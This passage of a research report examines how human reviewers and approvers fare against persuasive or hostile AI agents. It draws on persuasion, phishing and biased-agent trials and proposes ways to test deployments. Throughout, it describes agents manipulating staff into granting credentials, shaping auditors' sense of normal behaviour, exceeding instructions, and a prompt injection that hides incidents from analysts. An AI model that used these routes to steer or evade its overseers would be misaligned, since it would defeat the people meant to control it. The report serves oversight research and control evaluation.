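Incidents such as the attack on the open-source project show what agents will try. Researchers run experiments to measure how often people go along with an AI, comparing people who talked to a persuasive AI with similar people who did not. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews dozens of studies the institute did on this over two years, with more than 80,000 participants in total.

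The main experiments measured opinions, petition signatures and small donations, none of which breaches company policy. Phishing trials, which test whether fraudulent messages can get people to click a link or give up a password, are closer to what could go wrong at the payroll company.

### Against debaters and fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared several AI models with human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI that was trying to change their mind, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

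The AI did better than every group of human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had three weeks' notice, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers also hired canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | How much further the AI moved it (points) |
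|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place. Their improvement was not statistically significant. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to a debater's message length and writing speed. It then tied with the coached debaters. A company could limit an agent's messages to staff in the same way, though this study did not involve workplace decisions.

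Participants were also bad at noticing when a persuader was wrong. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

In another experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers raised money for Save the Children, a charity that the canvassers' firm had worked for from 2016 to 2023. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. On average, people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

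Most of these effects wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

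The fading would matter a lot to a political campaign that needs people to stay persuaded until polling day. It is less reassuring for a company, because the infrastructure engineer at the payroll company has to agree only once, and a permanent credential keeps working after the engineer changes their mind.

### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with a total of 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models tried to persuade participants to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the campaign.

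The conversations lasted about seven minutes on average and raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, a news summary of AISI's review, Faisal (2026) reports that about 21% of people signed without the persuasion and about 40% with it. Those figures fit only the second experiment.

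The researchers also found that the AI's effect on people's opinions did not predict its effect on their actions. They ran 15 versions of the first experiment, with different models and instructions, and the versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The second experiment gave the same result. The AI changed opinions mostly among people who did not already support the cause, but it changed behaviour mostly among people who did.

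This makes experiments on opinions a poor guide to whether the engineer would issue a credential. It also suggests that an agent might not need to change anyone's mind, since an engineer who already wants the payment export to succeed may be more like a supporter who hasn't got round to signing.

Signing a petition does the signer little harm. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could steer people towards choices that were bad for them. Its 233 participants considered hypothetical decisions about either money, such as which product to buy, or emotional problems, such as how to handle a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to either a neutral AI assistant or one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option.

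In the financial decisions, participants moved to a harmful option about 60% of the time after talking to an assistant with a hidden aim. With the neutral assistant, the rate was 28% or 36% (the paper gives both figures). In the emotional decisions, the rates were about 42% with the hidden-aim assistant and about 13% with the neutral one. Instructing the AI in psychological tactics did not significantly change these rates.

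The participants had nothing at stake, and even the neutral assistant left many of them with a worse financial choice, so the hidden aim accounts for only part of the 60%. More worryingly, at least three-quarters of the participants whose assistant had a hidden aim rated it as helpful. A company that relied on staff to report a manipulative agent might therefore get very few reports.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

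Simon argues that persuading someone in a conversation is easier than getting their attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. The experiments on opinions and petitions avoided the attention problem by paying people to have the conversation.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's political views during everyday use. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other participants kept the unmodified chatbot, and some of them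 had a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The 1-point change was too small to distinguish from zero, but the researchers found a small, statistically significant effect when they combined three questions about basic income.

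One reason for the difference is that basic income rarely came up. Even after the researchers added features to the platform to encourage talk about the economy, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never encountered the subject.

The covert arguments were also weak when they reached someone. The chatbot typically wrote 54 words about basic income in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Even among people who received at least one covert argument, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation. Users who gave the chatbot more openings to raise the subject received more of these arguments but did not change their views more.

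Participants noticed something, too. They were more likely to rate the covertly persuasive chatbot as biased and less willing to keep using it.

This is good evidence against the fear that an AI could gradually change its users' politics through occasional remarks, but much weaker evidence about an agent that wants access to a database. Such an agent can raise the subject of access itself, because asking for access and approval is part of its job. It can also argue at length for what it wants and hide only the reason. In those respects its position is closer to the open conversation, which shifted participants' views even though they clearly recognised it as an attempt to persuade them.

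Simon's point about existing views may help the company more. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm opinions on it, whereas an infrastructure engineer may have very firm opinions about who gets an administrator credential.

### Phishing trials

The phishing trials counted clicks, so they do not show how many people would have handed over a password. But employers tell their staff not even to click on such links.

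*Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested phishing messages tailored to the recipient. Of the people who received a control message, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for messages from either human experts or a fully automated AI system, and 56% when a person helped the AI. These rates are imprecise because the four groups had only 101 participants in total.

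A much larger field experiment at a university, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, had 7,741 participants, according to BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin. Phishing Tackle, a security company, gives the following click rates.

| Kind of message | Share of recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Personalised, written by AI | 10.0% |
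| Personalised, written by a person | 24.2% |

Only 100 people received the last kind of message, but even allowing for that, the human attackers did clearly better than the AI. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes another study, of 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written phishing from inside the organisation was as effective as messages written by communications professionals.

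The success rate for personalised AI messages was 54% in one trial and 10% in another. The recipients and messages differed, and a company has no good way to tell which figure is closer to its own rate.

Security training seems to help very little. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomised trial in which more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation were sent ten simulated phishing campaigns. The trial found no significant relationship between having recently completed annual security training and falling for the emails. Extra training for people who had just fallen for a test email reduced clicking by only 2%.

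*Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, UC San Diego's own account of the trial, suggests that the training was ineffective partly because three-quarters of users spent a minute or less on the extra material. AI did not write the phishing emails in this trial. A separate study, *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025), also found training ineffective.

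The healthcare trial also shows that a single click rate can be misleading. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for some emails, while more than 30% fell for others. In the first month, 10% of employees clicked on a link, but by the eighth month, more than half had clicked on at least one.

Ho and colleagues recommend spending on technical protections instead, such as two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. This makes a stolen password much less useful to an outsider, but it would do little to stop an employee from knowingly giving the company's own AI agent more access.

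### What carries over to a workplace

These results support the premise that AI can influence people, but the payroll company can't use them to estimate how often a conversation would lead to a harmful step. Its calculation for 2,000 conversations assumed a 1-in-10,000 chance in each. Even the least effective email in the healthcare trial got clicks at about 180 times that rate. But clicking a link is a much smaller step than issuing a permanent administrator credential, and nobody in these experiments had to decide whether to do anything like that.

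An employee at work differs from a paid participant in several ways, some of which should make an agent's job harder and others easier.

| Difference at work | Likely effect on compliance | What these experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| The request may break a rule | Lower | Clicks on phishing links, but no knowing breach of policy |
| Staff may face sanctions | Lower | Nothing |
| Staff can ask a colleague | Probably lower | Nothing |
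| Staff have had security training | Slightly lower at best | Clicks on phishing links, with little or no benefit from training |
| The agent knows the workplace | Higher | Clicks on personalised phishing, but not an agent's requests |
| Staff use the agent for months | Unclear | Opinions and attachment, but not compliance |
| The agent has been helpful before | Probably higher | Trust in a chatbot and changes of opinion |
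| One person's agreement is enough | Higher | How many employees clicked at least once |

The threat of dismissal can deter an employee only if they realise they are about to break a rule. The engineer would probably refuse to send customers' bank details to a private address. But giving an agent access to live data for a real project is part of the engineer's job, so the request may look entirely proper. Sanctions should therefore protect the company best against obviously improper requests, though this is a guess, and none of these experiments tested it.

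Phishing trials may make staff look more vulnerable than they are, because researchers try to stop them from helping one another. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year-long trial that split employees into 30 groups, partly to keep them from warning each other about the test emails. This makes it easier to measure how each person responds alone, but it removes a defence that staff normally have, similar to the bystander's warning in the incident that AISI reported.

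A colleague may also argue against the agent more successfully than a champion debater could. The persuaders in the debating experiment were strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A respected member of the security team could be such a persuader.

In the university trial, personalised AI messages got roughly two and a half times as many clicks as generic ones. Personalisation seems to matter much less for changing political opinions. Simon describes an earlier study by AISI and others in which tailoring arguments to people's attitudes and demographics had little effect. Perhaps knowing what someone is working on makes a request more believable, while knowing their age or politics doesn't make an argument much better. If so, a workplace agent has the more useful kind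 of knowledge, because it needs to know what people are working on to do its job.

**Long contact and past helpfulness.** Of these experiments, only the study of covert argument followed people using the same persuasive assistant for months. During the first four weeks, before the covert arguments about basic income began, average trust in the chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. People who trusted it seemed to change their views somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant. Four weeks of planning trips and checking facts with a chatbot is also weak evidence of how people would respond to an agent that had saved them hours every week for a year.

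Other research has looked at emotional attachment. In the talk *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, AISI researcher Gausen (2025) describes studies in which people came to seek more AI companionship while enjoying it less. An employee attached to an agent might find it harder to refuse its requests, but measuring attachment alone cannot show whether that happens.

A political campaign has to move a large share of its audience, so a shift of 1 percentage point is usually a disappointment. But a hostile agent that wants a credential needs to move only one person who can issue it. The average effect could be close to zero even if a few people would agree to almost anything.

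Readers could also attribute too much to persuasion. These experiments measure how much more a persuasive AI moves people than a neutral conversation or a generic message does. At work, people may approve requests without any persuasion, as most of Anthropic's testers did with a clearly dangerous command. Where staff already approve nearly everything, an agent has little to gain from being more persuasive.

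## When reviewers and auditors rely on the system they check

A reviewer may base a verdict on the AI's own summary or reach it with the AI's help, even though evaluators trust human verdicts because they come from outside the AI. At the payroll company, the second developer could ask the coding agent why it rewrote part of the payment export, find the answer sensible and approve the change. The company would then record a human review of the code, though most of the reasoning came from the agent.

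### What makes a review independent

A review is independent of an AI to the extent that the reviewer would have reached the same verdict on the same facts if the AI had favoured the opposite one. This requires four things, which the table applies to the security analyst who audits flagged actions at the payroll company.

| What the reviewer needs | An analyst who has it | An analyst who lacks it |
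|---|---|---|
| Their own evidence | Reads the server's log of commands | Reads the agent's summary of what it ran |
| Their own criteria | Knows beforehand which uses of live data are acceptable | Accepts the agent's view of what is normal for the task |
| Time | Can follow up anything odd | Has 40 more alerts to clear by lunch |
| The power to refuse | Can block the action | Can only comment after it has run |

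Passi and Singh list slightly different requirements for oversight: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. They argue that companies concentrate on intervention. A pause button is little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

Independence does not guarantee accuracy, since an analyst who decided by tossing a coin would be independent of the agent but useless. If the agent were honest and capable, an analyst who always trusted it might be right most of the time. But control evaluations assume a hostile AI, and an analyst who trusts a hostile AI will clear any action it presents as safe.

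People can easily lose their own criteria without noticing. Passi and Singh point out that the phrase "removed outliers" in a scientific paper can hide important judgements about which measurements counted as errors. If an agent makes those judgements, a reviewer who checks only the final calculation will find nothing wrong with it.

### A trial with a secretly biased agent

Professionals who work with agents usually assume that they still make the important decisions themselves, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of that assumption. The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what caused what. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code. They had to estimate how much an advisory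 programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then recommend whether to extend or discontinue it.

Four decisions along the way each had two defensible answers. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list:

- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per amount spent on running the farm
- whether to adjust for differences in the farms' levels of yield or compare how the yields changed over time
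- whether to assess the cooperative's full membership or only the farms enrolled in the programme
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more

For each participant, a coin flip decided which answer the agent would favour on each question, and another decided which final recommendation it would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that the agent's hidden instructions required it to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The participants did not know about the coin flips, and none of them guessed.

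People might ordinarily agree with an agent because it is right. Here, a coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, so participants who used only their own judgement would have agreed with it about half the time. On the four analytical decisions, participants agreed with it 86% of the time, which means they were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative.

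| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Analytical decisions that matched the agent's assigned preference | 86% (50% by chance) |
| Switched sides after the agent disagreed with a position they had taken | 60% |
| Participants who repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices | 77% |
| Participants who mentioned the agent in any of their answers | 15% |
| Participants who rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's | 52% |

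Many participants probably had no opinion for the agent to change. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose differently.

The agent's preference had a smaller effect on the final recommendation, about 17 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The trial had only 50 recommendations to compare, one per person. However, Herdagdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the recommendations from just the agent's preferences on the four earlier decisions, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that an agent can affect a conclusion without arguing for it, by influencing how people measure things. Similarly,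 an agent under audit might not need to argue that a flagged action was safe if it had already shaped the auditor's idea of normal behaviour.

The participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, so poor memory does not explain why so few mentioned the agent. They may have just answered the question, since a statistician who has to justify a method will normally give statistical reasons, whoever suggested it. But a manager reading those answers could not have told that the agent was involved. The participants' confidence would not have revealed it either, because KIberblick reports that people who followed the agent every time were as sure of their recommendations as everyone else.

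The trial does not show that 86% of reviewers would approve sabotage. The agent argued honestly and neither option was harmful, so going along with the agent was a reasonable way to save time. The sample was small, and everyone did the same task with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. Seventeen participants had already started when the researchers registered their analysis plan.

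The agent's instructions to take a side were also unusual, but agents have preferences without such instructions. When run with no assigned preference, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

This consistency makes second opinions less valuable. Suppose two analysts each follow their agent 86% of the time and would otherwise have no preference. If both agents favour the same option, the analysts will agree with each other

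0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 76%

of the time, even though the evidence supports both options equally well. If the agents favour opposite options, the analysts will agree only 24% of the time. Two reviewers at the same company probably use the same model, so a manager could easily mistake its habits for a consensus among experts.

### An AI with a job title

How carefully people check an AI may also depend on what their employer calls it. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in personnel and finance. About 23% said that their organisation listed AI agents on charts of its staff or workflows. In an experiment, managers then reviewed and signed off five documents containing deliberate errors. Personnel managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budgets. Everyone in the same field got the same documents, but the researchers attributed them to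 an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee.

Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. But managers whose organisations already put AI on the org chart caught 16% fewer errors when they thought the documents were written by an AI employee rather than an AI tool. That was a drop of 7 percentage points, which implies that they caught about 44% of the errors under the "tool" label and 37% under the "employee" label.

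These managers also assigned about 9 percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and 8 points more to the AI system. One manager said in an interview that if the AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology." But the manager still signs, and the company cannot discipline the technology.

The "employee" label also made these managers 22 percentage points more likely to ask for additional review. This could be a sensible precaution if the next reviewer checks the work from scratch, but the two reviewers might also each leave the careful reading to the other. Wiles and colleagues recommend review standards that stop people from escalating work instead of making the effort themselves.

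The subgroup result needs confirmation because it comes from a preliminary draft and rests on only about 290 managers (23% of the sample), spread over three labels. The researchers assigned the labels at random but could not assign managers to organisations. Organisations that put AI on their charts tend to be larger, are more often in technology or finance, and have managers who are more enthusiastic about AI. The low rate of error-catching under both AI labels may be the more useful warning for an evaluator who assumes perfect review.

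### Fatigue, automation bias and loss of skill

Testers in Anthropic's coding study showed approval fatigue, becoming less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on. Many users avoid approval requests altogether. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

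A user who approves a whole class of commands in advance can't consider what the agent later does with them. If the user's company counts every permitted command as approved by a person, it counts one decision many times.

Some of Anthropic's other figures are more encouraging. Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, and seem to have moved from checking each step beforehand to watching and stepping in. This can work well when a mistake develops slowly enough for someone to notice, but it is less useful against a single irreversible action. Such actions seem to be rare, at 0.8% of those Anthropic sampled, but a hostile agent could choose when to take one.

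Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it can affect even alert people. It often occurs with anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a suggestion if they hear it before forming their own view. Mitchell and colleagues describe experienced developers who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, and who treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do. These shortcuts usually save time, but they depend on the agent reporting its plans and tests accurately.

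People who use a system for a long time can also lose the skill needed to check it. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation. The more work a system does, the less its operators practise and the less they know about its current state, yet they still have to take over when something unusual goes wrong. The developer who used to write the payroll company's bank export by hand would know how it tends to fail. After two years of approving the agent's changes, that developer might not recognise a new kind of failure, and a colleague hired in the meantime might never have learned how the export usually fails.

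Mitchell and colleagues think AI agents create the same problem, including for experts who work slightly outside their specialism, such as an experienced programmer using an unfamiliar language. Their position paper takes much of its evidence from other kinds of automation, so a company can't use it to predict how quickly its own reviewers will lose their skills. Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because its users become complacent.

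They also did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where the review process was much stronger. Biologists and computer scientists there gave agents repeatable research tasks and judged whether the agents' methods were scientifically acceptable. Some agents appeared to have completed a task but had taken a shortcut, misaligned the data or used a flawed reference. The team could discover this because it had set the conditions beforehand and examined the logs as well as the results. Evaluating agents was also the team's job, so its members were not trying to finish other work at the same time.

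*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses Anthropic's study of its own staff, which found that agents spent more time waiting for human input than working. A reviewer in that position knows that every extra minute of reading keeps an agent idle, and so feels pressure to read less even without a deadline.

### Keeping the agent's explanations out of the review

Anthropic's automated replacement for human approval reads the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not use them to persuade the checking model to make a bad decision. In the company's tests, including the explanations and tool output made the check worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had asked for. A developer approving commands at a terminal,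 by contrast, has usually been reading the agent's explanations.

In the coding study, the automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers refused. Anthropic also gives enough detail to calculate how much the check's blocks overlapped with the testers' refusals.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
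| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the software blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Since the two did not influence each other, some commands were probably harder to recognise as dangerous. Together, they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, compared with 89.0% for the software alone. A second reviewer may therefore add very little, even without seeing the first one's decision.

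These figures are part of Anthropic's case for its own product. The automated check also missed 17% of 52 real examples of Claude going beyond its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly counted the user as having consented. The check still depends on people because it treats the user's agreement as evidence that an action is allowed. Anthropic advises against using it in place of careful human review of critical infrastructure.

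### When the auditor's verdict counts as the truth

An auditor may catch an approver's mistake, but there may be nobody left to notice the auditor's own mistakes, because the company also uses the auditor's verdict to decide whether an attack took place.

Suppose the monitor at the payroll company flags 1,000 actions in a year, of which 50 are harmful. The analyst recognises 30 of the harmful actions and clears the other 20.

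| | What happened | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions among those flagged | 50 | 30 |
| Harmful actions stopped after review | 30 (60%) | 30 (100%) |
| False alarms | 950 | 970 |
| Share of alerts that were real | 5% | 3% |

If the analyst had cleared 45 of the harmful actions, the company would have recorded only five attacks and would again appear to have stopped them all. The recorded success rate is 100% as long as the analyst recognises at least one attack, however many others he or she misses.

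The mistakes also make the monitor look worse than it is. The manager sees that reviewers judged only 3% of alerts to be real and may raise the alarm threshold. If the company uses the verdicts to train the monitor, the monitor will learn to treat the 20 missed attacks as harmless. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a similar feedback loop, in which training on people's responses reinforces the effects of poor oversight.

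Companies later discover some of the errors that reviewers miss. If an agent diverts a salary payment, the employee will complain, and the company can go back to the alert that the analyst cleared. But if an agent copies customers' bank details, the company may never find out, or may find out months later with no idea how it happened.

Testers in a control evaluation know which actions were attacks because they arranged them, so they could measure an auditor's error rate by checking the auditor's verdicts against this knowledge. The usual set-up includes no such verdicts. In the earlier example, where safety fell from 90% to 63%, the test result would therefore still have been 90%, whatever the auditor's real error rate.

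### Whether specialist auditors do better

An evaluator could fairly object that much of this evidence does not come from professional auditors. Unlike a developer clicking through requests, an auditor is a specialist who knows that the AI may be hostile and is looking for harm. The analysts in Anthropic's trial were not auditing anyone, and the testers in its coding study did not know which behaviour the researchers were measuring. The maintainer who refused the malicious code in AISI's incident was also better placed than most users, because he had been warned and had no working relationship with the agent.

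Specialists can also benefit from relying on an AI. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested a Microsoft agent that helps security analysts sort suspicious emails reported by staff. Analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many real threats per minute as a control group, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Bono works for Microsoft, but the gains are large. They came partly from the order in which the agent presented the emails and partly from its explanations. The explanations could help only because the analysts took them seriously, which would also help an agent that misled them.

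Studies of other professions are less encouraging. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which estate agents with an average of seven to nine years' experience valued properties after seeing manipulated asking prices. These prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property's features and their own judgement. The analysts who justified their choices without mentioning Claude gave similar explanations.

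The same article describes 50 professional mammography readers who examined cases with and without software that marks possible cancers. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the software. These readers were specialists looking for signs of harm, and the software still made them miss some, though six people is a very small sample and the software was much simpler than current AI.

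The study by Shenoy and colleagues is the closest test of a warned auditor. Its participants knew they were looking for sabotage but still did not do significantly better than chance. However, sabotage in AI research is unusually hard to spot. A security analyst should find it much easier to recognise a command that sends bank details to an outside address, because a clear rule forbids it and the address appears in the log.

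An analyst's specialist knowledge helps less when judging an alert depends on what the task required. If the monitor flags the coding agent for reading live salary records, the analyst can confirm from the log that the agent read them but can't tell whether the export project needed them. The obvious person to ask is the first developer, who may have got the answer from the agent.

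## How to test a deployment with its people included

The payroll company could find out how people respond to a hostile agent by running trials with volunteers, holding drills among its own staff, or having language models play the staff. It could instead assume that a given person does whatever the agent asks, and test what happens next.

| Method | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
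|---|---|---|
| Trial with consenting participants | How much an AI's influence changes what people do, and how often common mistakes happen | That a disastrous mistake is extremely rare |
| Field exercise | That a particular route to harm works in the real workplace | That no other route works |
| People simulated by language models | Which attacks and safeguards deserve closer testing | How often real people would comply |
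| Assuming that a person complies | How much harm the agent could then do | Whether that person really would comply |

### Trials with volunteers

Google DeepMind (2026) describes a design for testing manipulation. Researchers recruit participants and record their attitudes, then randomly assign them to a comparison group without AI or to an AI that steers them, explicitly or not. Afterwards, the researchers measure attitudes again, observe what participants do, and debrief them.

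The payroll company could adapt this by hiring infrastructure engineers from elsewhere to handle a day of access requests at an invented firm. Some would work with an agent that was trying to get a permanent administrator credential, and others with an agent that was only doing its task. Comparing the groups would show the effect of the attempt. The company should also check how often engineers gave the harmless agent too much access, because a credential issued out of habit is just as dangerous.

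Dassanayake and colleagues think realistic tests of manipulation need human participants. They noted in 2025 that researchers had studied AI manipulation extensively in simple settings, but had not yet tested a model that used it to pursue a misaligned goal, such as disabling oversight.

Trials are good at measuring frequent failures. Suppose 200 security analysts each judge one harmful action, and 60 of them clear it. The company can be 95% confident that analysts like these clear between about 24% and 37% of such actions. If the monitor flags 90% of attacks, as in the earlier example, real safety is between 57% and 68%.

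Volunteers know they are in a study, and the firm they are protecting does not exist. This could make them more careless than real staff, or more suspicious if they guess what the researchers are measuring. They may also be harder to influence than a real company's most trusting employee, whom a hostile agent would look for.

### Drills in the workplace

A field exercise tests the company's own staff while they do their normal work. Phishing drills are the most familiar kind, and penetration tests are another.

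Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that penetration tests of systems that use AI should also look for failures that involve no break-in. In their example, prompt injection leads a security team's AI assistant to downgrade a serious incident and never pass it to a human analyst, although no server or password has been compromised. To count an error as a successful attack, the testers have to show that an attacker with stated abilities could feasibly cause the AI's behaviour, and that this behaviour defeated a purpose the system was meant to serve.

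The payroll company could apply the same standard when the AI is the attacker and a person makes the mistake. Its stated purpose might be to stop agents from reading bank details after their tasks end. A drill would then count as a successful attack if the engineer issued a credential that let the agent keep reading them, but not if the engineer was just slow to reply. The report should record how often the attack worked and under what conditions, so that the company can repeat the attack after fixing the problem.

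One successful attempt proves that a route exists, but one failed attempt is only weak evidence that none does, because the same request might have worked on a different engineer or on a busier day.

In a drill, unlike in a trial with strangers, the engineer has a real workload, uses the company's actual approval software and can ask a colleague whether a request looks odd. The company should let staff warn one another, which many phishing trials don't allow, and record whether the warnings help.

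The exercise must not cause the harm it is testing for. The credential can open a decoy database, and testers can send prepared messages in the agent's name so that no untrusted model talks freely to staff. If a model writes the messages instead, the company needs precautions like the internet limits and live monitoring that AISI introduced after its agents targeted strangers.

### Consent and deception

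Researchers who need participants to behave naturally often describe a study in general terms when asking for consent and explain its exact purpose afterwards. Anthropic's coding study worked roughly this way.

A University of Zurich experiment shows what can happen when researchers test people without their consent. The researchers used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The users did not know they were in an experiment or an AI had written the comments. Some comments described invented experiences, and one account posed as a survivor of sexual assault. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, but its moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They made it public in April 2025, and after widespread criticism the researchers decided not to publish their results.

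The researchers had argued that the subject was important and that a realistic test required people who did not know about it. They were probably right that telling users would have changed the results. But the users had come to the forum to discuss sincere opinions with other people. The experiment took away their choice about whether to be studied, and it produced no published finding.

Employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer. One reasonable compromise is for the company to ask staff once a year for permission to run drills at unannounced times, let them decline without giving a reason, and have someone outside their management keep the individual results. Nobody should be punished for failing a drill. Letting people decline can bias the results, because those who decline may differ from those who agree. For example, the engineers who most dislike being tested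 might also be the strictest about access.

Some attacks are unsuitable to test even on willing participants. Dassanayake and colleagues doubt that experiments on people can cover blackmail, bribery and coercion, and expect testers to use another AI as the target. The company also can't consent for outsiders, such as the volunteer who maintains the compression library it uses.

### People simulated by language models

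A simulated engineer needs no consent, suffers no harm and forgets everything when the tester resets the run. Developers already use language models to play the customer when they test customer service agents.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, checked how realistic such simulations are. They used a test in which an agent handles airline and retail requests, and had 451 people play the customers on 165 tasks. They then had 31 language models play the customers on the same tasks. They combined six measures, including how customers shared information and reacted to errors, into a score for resemblance to people. Different groups of people scored 92.7 out of 100 when compared with one another, while the best simulator scored 76.0.

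The simulated customers were too helpful. They gave the agent more information at the start than real people did and complained less when it made mistakes. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, it was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and wrote a short message 1% of the time, compared with 29%. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with real people but up to 77.8% with simulated ones.

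More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a prompt meant to make one simulator more realistic. Some of its habits became more human, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

In a control evaluation, an overly cooperative engineer would make the deployment look more dangerous than it is. A company might accept an error in that direction, but it can't count on the error going that way. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a collection of online discussions in which people had stated whether a reply changed their mind. It had language models judge the same replies and measured their agreement with the people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.079 and 0.178.

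The models gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did, and more to signs of credibility. A red team that practised on simulated staff might therefore perfect its official-looking requests and never discover that a real engineer would give in to a colleague's distress about a missed deadline.

Results also depend on which model plays the person. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), replacing Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated user changed the same agent's success rate by nearly 9 percentage points.

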